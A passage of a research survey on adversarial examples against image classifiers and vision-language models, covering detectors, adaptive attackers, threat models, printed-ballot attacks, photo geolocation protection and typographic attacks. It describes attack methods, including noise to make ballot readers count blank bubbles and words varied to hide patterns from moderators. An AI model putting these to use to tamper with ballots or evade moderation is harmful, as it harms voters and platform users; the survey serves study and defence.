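A detector can also examine the classifier's activations instead of the pixels. A picture of a dog that the network labels "cat" may produce activations unlike those of real cats. LID, for example, measures how far a picture's activations lie from those of its nearest neighbours, and NIC learns what is normal for each layer and for the step from one layer to the next. This approach makes no assumption about how the attacker altered the picture, so it could in principle work for both additive and non-additive perturbations.

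### Feature squeezing

The best-known check on the stability of an answer comes from Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. They simplify ("squeeze") the picture, run the classifier on both versions and add up the differences between the two lists of probabilities:

score = ‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁.

Here g(x) is the list of probabilities for the possible labels. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked picture of a cat probabilities of 0.05 for "cat" and 0.95 for "dog", and gives the squeezed version 0.90 and 0.10. The score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7, out of a maximum of 2. The detector flags any picture whose score is above a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that no more than 5% of the clean pictures used for tuning exceeded it. For CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14.

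Different squeezers suit different norms. Rounding every MNIST pixel to black or white removes l-infinity noise of 0.3 from any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, as nearly all do. It does little against l0 noise, which changes a few pixels completely. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small block, so it removes isolated extreme pixels. Since the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, the full detector applies several squeezers and uses the highest score.

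| Feature squeezing, eleven noise attacks | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detection rates behind these averages vary widely by attack. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every example from Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack but only 21% of those from the one-step sign method. Xu and colleagues suspect that the sign method's larger noise survives squeezing. Later tests support this. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that feature squeezing caught 0.2% of pictures with PGD noise of 16 grey levels, far below its 5% false-alarm rate. If the wrong answer is stable enough to survive squeezing, the attacked picture gets a low score and looks safer than a clean one.

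A detector can also test a picture by moving its pixels instead of smoothing them. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) flips each picture horizontally and checks the prediction. This detected Carlini and Wagner's noise on ImageNet almost perfectly when the attacker didn't know about the detector. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022) reports less encouraging results from comparing nine ways of altering a picture on 1,440 samples, half of them clean. Moving pixels usually exposed noise better than changing their values, but no single alteration was reliable, and false alarms were frequent.

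### What a transformation leaves behind

Resampling a picture tends to remove the fine detail that noise adds. If a row of pixels alternates between 100 and 120, shifting it by half a pixel averages each pair of neighbours and makes every value 110. In a rotated picture, the sampling points fall close to original pixels in some places and halfway between them in others, so sharper and blurrier areas alternate in a regular pattern. Rotation may also leave black corners.

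Smoothing is a poor test for a deformation. Xiao and colleagues found that blurring restored fewer correct labels for images attacked with stAdv than for images attacked with noise. A small extra rotation might work better, because most pictures in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments fooled the network at only a few of the angles they tested.

Recolouring leaves edges where they were but changes which pixel values occur. If someone brightens a picture by 10% and rounds the result, a value of 4 becomes 4.4 and rounds back to 4, while 5 becomes 5.5 and rounds up to 6. No pixel then has the value 5, and similar gaps appear at regular intervals up the scale.

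People often straighten, resize and brighten photographs, and these edits leave the same traces as attacks that make the same changes. Finding such traces is therefore evidence that an image was edited, but much weaker evidence that it was attacked.

The two families look different in a frequency analysis, which separates fine detail from gradual changes. In 2026 Xie and colleagues plotted perturbations from five attacks on CIFAR-100: l-infinity noise, l2 noise, recolouring, stAdv and an attack that changes the hidden variables of an image generator. The attacks formed separate clusters when plotted by frequency but overlapped heavily when plotted by pixel values, so a program could use frequency to tell one attack from another. Telling an attacked picture from a clean one is harder in practice because the defender doesn't have the original to subtract.

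### The same detectors on both families

Few experiments test the same detector on both kinds of perturbation. The most useful is the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues, which includes rotations and shifts alongside many noise attacks. The table gives each detector's detection rates on CIFAR-10, counting only images that fooled the classifier. Where a detector's false-alarm rate depended on the attack, the table lists the rate for noise attacks first.

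| Detector | What it checks | Average over 18 noise attacks | Rotations and shifts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | Local contrast | 47.9% | 31.7% | 6.6% |
| MagNet | Reconstruction error | 10.1% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Feature squeezing | Stability of the answer | 43.9% | 22.5% | 5.1% |
| KD+BU | How typical the activations are, and how unsure the network is | 46.3% | 44.2% | 3.9%, 3.1% |
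| LID | Distance to neighbouring activations | 67.1% | 94.2% | 10.0%, 5.3% |
| NIC | Activations in every layer | 78.7% | 48.8% | 10.1% |
| DNR | Confidence of extra classifiers that read the activations | 27.2% | 56.2% | 10.0% |
| SFAD | Confidence and agreement of similar extra classifiers | 51.7% | 92.9% | 10.9% |

The three detectors that check pixels or squeeze the picture all did worse on rotations than on noise, as expected from the cues they use. Detectors that use activations had mixed results. DNR and SFAD did much better on rotations than on noise, but probably not because the pictures had moved, since SFAD also caught 90% to 96% of pictures from three black-box noise attacks. The 18 attacks in the noise average use gradients, and many of them push the network towards high confidence in the wrong answer. An attacker without gradients has less control over confidence, which leaves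 more signs of doubt for a detector to pick up.

LID's 94.2% needs a different caution because the researchers retrained LID and KD+BU for each attack, so LID had already seen rotated examples. NSS is a fairer test of whether a noise detector can detect movement, because its training examples contained only PGD noise. Its results varied widely between datasets. It detected 99.9% of rotated pictures of house numbers but only 12% of rotated MNIST digits. On Tiny-ImageNet it flagged fewer rotated pictures (0.06%) than clean ones (22%), possibly because interpolation had smoothed away detail that the detector misclassifies as noise.

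The comparison covers only one kind of non-additive attack and leaves out flow fields and recolouring. The attack was also fairly weak, since the CIFAR-10 classifier got 53% of the transformed pictures right, compared with 3% in Engstrom and colleagues' grid search on another network. The false-alarm rates come from ordinary dataset pictures, so they don't measure how often these programs would flag a photograph that someone tilted by accident.

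### Pictures made with diffusion models

A diffusion-based attack redraws the whole picture, so a detector has no separate layer of noise to find. SemDiff, one of the attacks in Dai's thesis, generates a picture from random noise and adjusts several meaningful attributes until the classifier fails. Because there is no original picture x, the difference x' − x is undefined, and so is any limit on its size.

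A program trained to recognize generated pictures might flag the result, but it would also flag harmless generated pictures. Few detection rates are available for diffusion-made adversarial examples. In the *SCOOTER* tests, GPT-4o missed many pictures from two of the three diffusion attacks, which suggests that detection is hard even when the attacker is not trying to avoid it.

### Attackers who know about the detector

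The attackers in the eight-detector comparison knew the classifier but not the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten early detectors and found that attackers who knew about them could evade all ten. Several failed even against attackers who did not know about them. The properties that researchers had thought were inherent to adversarial examples came from particular attacks.

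Whether the attacker or the defender moves first explains much of the gap between published detection rates and these failures. When a detector is tested against a fixed list of attacks, the attacker has moved first. Goodfellow points out that the defender can then train on the attacks and usually wins, whereas defence becomes extremely difficult if the defender goes first and the attacker adapts.

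Feature squeezing did better than most in one such test, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. An attacker who knew the detector evaded it on 68% of MNIST digits when the changes could be any size, but many of the altered digits were unrecognizable or obviously suspicious. When changes were limited to 0.3, the attacker succeeded on 1%. Xu and colleagues appear to have obtained the lower figure by clipping perturbations found without a limit, which can ruin an otherwise successful attack, as it did in the l1 experiments by Shirian and colleagues.

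Detectors can also compare attribution maps, which show the parts of a picture that influenced the label. Dai describes universal noise optimized both to fool the classifier and to keep those maps looking normal.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for a large class of attacks, detecting adversarial examples and refusing to classify them is easier than classifying them correctly only by a factor of two in the size of the perturbation.

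His detector either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From any such detector we can build a classifier that always answers. Given a possibly altered picture x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
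2. If it rejects x̂, search for any picture x' within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and use the label of x'.
3. If no such picture exists, guess.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose the detector is robust at 8 grey levels in l-infinity and an attacker changes x by up to 4. If the detector accepts the result, its label is correct, because the picture is well within 8 levels of x. If it rejects the result, the search must find something, because the original x is within 4 levels of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different picture x', but

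d(x, x') ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x') ≤ 4 + 4 = 8,

so the detector's label for x' is correct too. Error-correcting codes follow the same logic: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 covers a ball with thousands of dimensions, so the classifier would be too slow to use. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. A detector therefore deserves suspicion if it implies a classifier far more robust than any known. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 did. One detector's reported 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against l2 noise of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best actual classifier reached 30%. The ImageNet results for feature squeezing imply 67% at an l2 distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best classifier.

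Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, so the tests were probably too easy, though the theorem can't rule out a real breakthrough. Certified results, which don't depend on the strength of any attack, fit the factor of two closely. One certified detector reached 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels, and one certified classifier reached 39% at 4.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 gives a slow but robust detector at ε. The detector rejects a picture if any picture within ε/2 of it gets a different label. He states this for every metric, but the proof needs a picture halfway between x and x̂, which doesn't always exist under some metrics. In l0, for example, if two pictures differ in three pixels, no picture is within 1.5 pixels of both. In l2 and l-infinity, a midpoint always exists if pixel values can be fractions.

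### Whether the argument covers transformations

Building a classifier from a detector requires a distance that is the same from x to x̂ as from x̂ to x, and that obeys the triangle inequality, which justified adding 4 and 4. LPIPS has both properties because it is an l2 distance between activations. The argument therefore covers any attack within an LPIPS limit, including rotations and recolourings that fall inside it.

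The size of a visible patch fails the test, as Tramèr notes. Suppose an attacker puts a 25-pixel patch in one corner of a CIFAR-10 picture, and the classifier's search changes 25 pixels in the opposite corner. The smallest rectangle that covers both changes is the whole picture, which has 1,024 pixels.

Limits on flow and colour can be asymmetric. A flow field can make two neighbouring positions sample the same point, so that one of the original values is lost and no flow field can restore it. A colour map that turns two shades into one is also irreversible. The altered picture is then close to the original by the attacker's measure, even though no change of the same kind can recover the original from it.

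Rotation comes closest to fitting. If rotations combined exactly, the angle between two pictures would have both properties, and a detector robust to 30 degrees would give a classifier robust to 15. That classifier would be practical because it would search only over the angle. Trying every whole degree from −15 to 15 takes 31 runs of the detector.

On a computer, however, rotations don't combine exactly, so a picture turned by 10 degrees and back comes out slightly blurred. If the detector recognizes objects despite slight blur, it will probably accept the turned-back copy, and the construction still works. If it rejects pictures that show traces of resampling, it will reject every copy the search produces, and the classifier can only guess. Detecting rotations could then be much easier than classifying rotated pictures correctly, but such a detector would also reject any photograph that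 had been straightened.

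## Threat models: what an attacker may change and who is watching

Not every attacker needs to hide the changes they make. A pirate who re-films a boxing match doesn't mind if viewers notice, but someone who tampers with a ballot has to get past the voter who fills it in. Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on defences mostly ignores this difference. They counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random picture and may only change it within a norm ball, but few of those papers name a real attacker who would face that limit.

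### Five kinds of permitted input

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by whether they must start from a particular image and by what requirements the image they submit must meet.

| Permitted input | Starting picture | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Given | Nobody can tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Given | The picture still shows the same person or thing | Posting a compromising photo of someone despite a social network's filter |
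| Unsuspicious input | Attacker's choice | A person takes it for a real input | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It delivers a certain kind of content | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", Gilmer et al. ask anyone who studies one of their five classes of attacker limits for security reasons to name a real system whose attackers face that limit. They found such systems for four of the classes, but not for indistinguishable changes. Many attackers would benefit from a change that is harder to see, since they could deny it or keep using it for longer. But if no invisible change works, they can make a visible one or start from a different picture.

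Often there is no original image. A spammer who puts an advertisement into an image designs the whole image to get past the filter, so there is nothing to centre a norm ball on. In the face-recognition example, a group of banned people trying to get any one member into a building can choose whom to send and how to disguise that person, as long as the guards see a normal, mostly uncovered face.

### Easier ways to cause the same error

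Papers on defences often mention an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Either attack requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows signs over.

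Making an imperceptible change to a licence plate is a disadvantage for the attacker, because if a traffic camera misreads the plate, a person reviewing the photograph can still read the correct number. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs would stop both the camera and the reviewer from reading it.

An attacker may be able to succeed without changing any pictures, by submitting unmodified ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". Adversarial training often makes it easier because it lowers accuracy on unmodified pictures. The attacker would need about 13 tries on average against Jordan and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network, but only about 5 against their noise-trained one.

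Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its noise budget of 0.3. They required only that the digit stay readable. Changing only the background reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries and without access to the weights.

### Norm balls as a test of generalization

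In a note to the paper, which he co-wrote, Goodfellow defends work on small norms as basic research that can reveal how deep networks fail and may later matter for security. On this view, a norm ball is a controlled test of generalization, meaning how well a model handles pictures it hasn't seen, and a failure is informative even if no real attacker would cause it.

This reply removes the need for a realistic attacker only in papers that make no claim about security. If norm balls test generalization, methods that succeed inside them should also help outside them, which researchers can check. Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow included, concede that the best methods train directly on norm-ball attacks and seem not to help against other threat models. Later experiments were slightly more favourable: training on noise gave some protection against flow fields, but almost none against rotations.

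Goodfellow also disagrees with his co-authors about accuracy on ordinary pictures. They think a defence that reduces it should be assumed to make a system less secure. He replies that ordinary test pictures don't represent what a system under attack receives, and that an error matters more if attackers can easily find and repeat it. He therefore thinks designers should estimate how often attacks will occur.

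For example, noise lowered the accuracy of Jordan and colleagues' ordinary network from 92.4% to 0%, and that of their noise-trained network from 81.3% to 38.1%. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, the noise-trained network is more accurate overall when

81.3(1 − p) + 38.1p > 92.4(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed about 23%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison in which another defence was worth using once attacks made up 7.1% of inputs. Both thresholds assume that attackers stay inside the norm ball. If they rotate the picture instead, the defence lowers ordinary accuracy and gives little in return.

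### Noise and movement in the hands of an attacker

An attacker who adds noise usually needs gradients, many queries or a substitute network, but one who rotates the picture may succeed with ten random tries. Attacks that use flow fields or recolouring usually need gradients too.

Adversarial noise depends on exact pixel values, which change when someone prints or photographs the picture. An attacker can produce a rotation or shift without controlling those values, by holding the camera at an angle.

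People also rotate images by accident, when they tilt cameras or feed paper crookedly into scanners. A company therefore has a reason to fix a weakness to rotation even if it expects no attackers. A weakness to adversarial noise matters mainly if someone exploits it, because the noise that cameras add is random and therefore far less harmful.

Small noise is much harder to spot than a 20-degree tilt when a viewer has the original for comparison. In most of Gilmer and colleagues' examples, nobody who might object has the original. A guard or a content moderator sees one picture and decides whether it looks normal, and a tilted photograph usually does.

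### Noise on printed ballots

Elections come closer to the case Gilmer and colleagues could not find. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) considers a classifier that decides whether each bubble on a paper ballot is blank or filled. The attacker controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside candidate A, so that the classifier reads it as filled.

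The voter must not notice the perturbation. Voters never see a clean copy of their own ballot, but they can compare the altered bubble with the untouched one for candidate B on the same page, so noise that would go unnoticed on its own might stand out.

An altered ballot can have three outcomes:

- A voter who chooses A covers the noise with ink, and A gets the vote as usual.
- A voter who leaves the race blank gives A a vote by accident.
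- A voter who chooses B appears to have marked both candidates, and in the worst case officials discard the vote.

Suppose B has a share b of the vote and leads A by a margin Δ. Each altered ballot reduces B's lead by 1 + Δ − b votes on average, so the attacker must alter at least Δ/(1 + Δ − b) of all ballots. If B has 50%, A has 48% and 2% of voters leave the race blank, the minimum is 0.02/0.52, or 3.8%. Among 100,000 ballots, the attacker would need to alter about 3,850 to expect a tie and about 4,800 to win with 95% probability, if the noise works every time.

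Kamal and colleagues set the noise limits by asking six US election-security experts to look at printed samples of attacks on four classifiers. For each type of noise, each expert chose a level that counted as imperceptible. The researchers used the most common choice across all four classifiers, which was 16/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 20 for l1. A bubble image has 2,000 pixels, so an l2 size of 2, spread evenly, changes each pixel by about 11 grey levels.

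The table shows accuracy under attack before and after printing and scanning.

| Classifier | l-infinity, 16/255 | l1, 20 | l2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT, a transformer | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |
| Linear classifier | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |
| VGG-16, a convolutional network | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0% → 94.6% |
| ResNet-20, a convolutional network | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97.1% | 0% → 98.9% |

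Half of the test bubbles were blank and half were filled. An accuracy of 50% often meant that the classifier misread every blank bubble but read every filled one correctly, which is what this attacker wants.

Printing and scanning almost completely protected ResNet-20 but hardly helped CaiT. Even if all of ResNet-20's errors under l1 noise were on blank bubbles, the attack would have worked on only about 6% of those bubbles. At that rate, the attacker in the example above would have to alter about two thirds of all ballots.

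Some of the CaiT results, which look worse for the defender, used noise that the panel considered visible. On samples made for CaiT, all six experts chose 4/255 or 8/255 for l-infinity, and none chose more than 4 for l1. The attacks therefore used at least twice the l-infinity noise and five times the l1 noise that any expert had accepted. The l2 result is sounder, because four of the six accepted a size of 2 or more. The best evidence for an imperceptible attack that survives printing comes from l2 noise on CaiT and on the linear classifier, where five of the six accepted that size. However, the panel was small, and experts may not notice the same things as voters.

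The attack would also leave evidence. In the example with 4,800 altered ballots, about 2,400 would appear to have two marks, far more than officials would expect. A hand count would find the right winner, because people would still see a blank bubble. The altered licence plate has the same problem. The attack works only if nobody checks the paper, and imperceptible noise makes such a check more reliable.

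An attacker would gain little by rotating the page, because the software aligns each scan with the original layout before cutting out the bubbles.

### Attacking the ballot reader without its weights

Kamal and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classifier's weights, because US voting standards forbid manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, drop this assumption and note that it is still unsettled how the rule applies to machine learning. Machine learning is not yet fully integrated into US elections, so both studies concern a possible future system.

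The tests covered eight classifiers and used the noise limits from the earlier panel. An attack that needs only the classifier's output probabilities reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 0.4% before printing, but its accuracy was 100% after the images were printed and scanned. Four of the eight classifiers made no errors on printed examples from any of the five query-based attacks.

One attack, l1 noise made to fool a substitute network, lowered accuracy more after printing than before for six of the eight classifiers. Accuracy on the printed examples fell to between 52% and 93%. Acharya and colleagues trained the substitute on scanned bubbles for the printed test, so the attack may have adapted to the printer. That can't be the whole explanation, because l-infinity and l2 noise made using a substitute mostly failed.

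Another possible reason is that l1 noise can concentrate in a few dark spots, which a printer reproduces more reliably than faint grey. But Kamal and colleagues found no clear link between how accurately the printer reproduced the noise and how well the attack worked. For example, single-pixel changes printed with little distortion but had almost no effect. The l1 limit of 20 is also the one the panel's choices for CaiT cast doubt on, so some voters may be able to see the most successful printed attack.

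### Altering a photo to hide where someone took it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, study a case in which the person who alters the photo is protecting someone. A stalker takes a photo from social media and asks a commercial vision-language model where it was taken. The photo's owner, or a platform or privacy service acting for the owner, had already altered it before publishing it so that the model names the wrong place.

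Friends see only the altered photo, so it has to look natural. The owner has the original and wants the two to look alike, but can try again or keep the photo private if the result is poor. The owner must alter the photo before publishing it and can't adapt it afterwards, while the stalker can clean it up or wait for a better model.

At each denoising step of a diffusion model, the method turns the latent code into an intermediate picture and scores that picture with GeoCLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a location. It then adjusts the code so that the picture better matches a false location, while penalizing speckle and altered edges.

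The researchers compared this with three methods that add pixel noise. The table gives the share of everyday photos that GPT-5 placed within a given distance of the true location.

| Photo | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19.1% | 59.3% | 89.3% |
| M-Attack (pixel noise) | 8.3% | 32.6% | 82.0% |
| GeoShield (pixel noise) | 10.0% | 48.2% | 92.6% |
| ReasonBreak (pixel noise) | 9.7% | 43.3% | 91.5% |
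| Diffusion method | 2.3% | 33.2% | 73.8% |

On these photos, the diffusion method was best at hiding the exact neighbourhood from all five commercial models tested. At 25 km, M-Attack did at least as well on three of the five models, although Wang and colleagues say the diffusion method consistently beat the other methods at that distance. With either method, GPT-5 still placed about a third of the photos within 25 km, close enough to identify the city.

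The diffusion method differs from M-Attack and GeoShield in two ways in this comparison. It changes a latent code, and its guidance comes from a network trained on map coordinates, while theirs comes from general image encoders. Its advantage may therefore come from the better guidance and not from the change being non-additive.

Three evaluators rated how natural the altered photos looked and how similar they were to the originals. The diffusion method scored above 4.85 out of 5 on both, well ahead of the pixel-noise methods. With only three evaluators, the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

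The protection still worked after the processing that social networks commonly apply. On a subset of the photos, GPT-5's average error was 194 km with the protection, and 208 km after the researchers also shrank the photos and saved them as JPEG files. A stalker does better by deliberately cleaning the photos with DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove adversarial changes. This reduced the average error to 50 km, compared with 20 km for unaltered photos. The owner therefore benefits if the alteration is hard for a program to detect as well as for a person to see, because a stalker who doesn't suspect it has no reason to clean the photo.

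### Tests of vision-language models

Recent research tests vision-language models against both faint noise and visible changes in their input images. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses gradients from the vision encoder, the part that converts a picture into numbers for the language model. This requires less access than a full white-box attack. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) bends pictures as if they were on wrinkled material and finds that the models are also vulnerable to this.

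Other tests use openly visible changes. *SCAM* (2025) collected real-world photographs containing misleading words and found that the words significantly affected leading models of the time. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces the weakness to CLIP, an image encoder that many of these models use, which can respond more to written words than to the objects around them. Shop signs and printed T-shirts put irrelevant words into ordinary photographs, so this weakness, like a weakness to rotation, can cause errors without an attacker.

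*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also includes unaltered photographs, chosen because an older classifier consistently got them wrong. This resembles the test set attack, except that the researchers have already selected the difficult photographs.

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) argues that when an attacker sees only the model's final answers, noise over the whole picture often has to be so strong that it is easier to notice than a few small patches. This is plausible, but it depends on how strong the noise is and where the patches are, so only tests on people could settle it.

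Sometimes the watcher sees many images. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, study attackers who add misleading words to a whole set of images. The attacker can leave the words readable but has to hide the pattern that connects them. A moderator could easily spot the same words on several images, so the attacker uses different words on each one.
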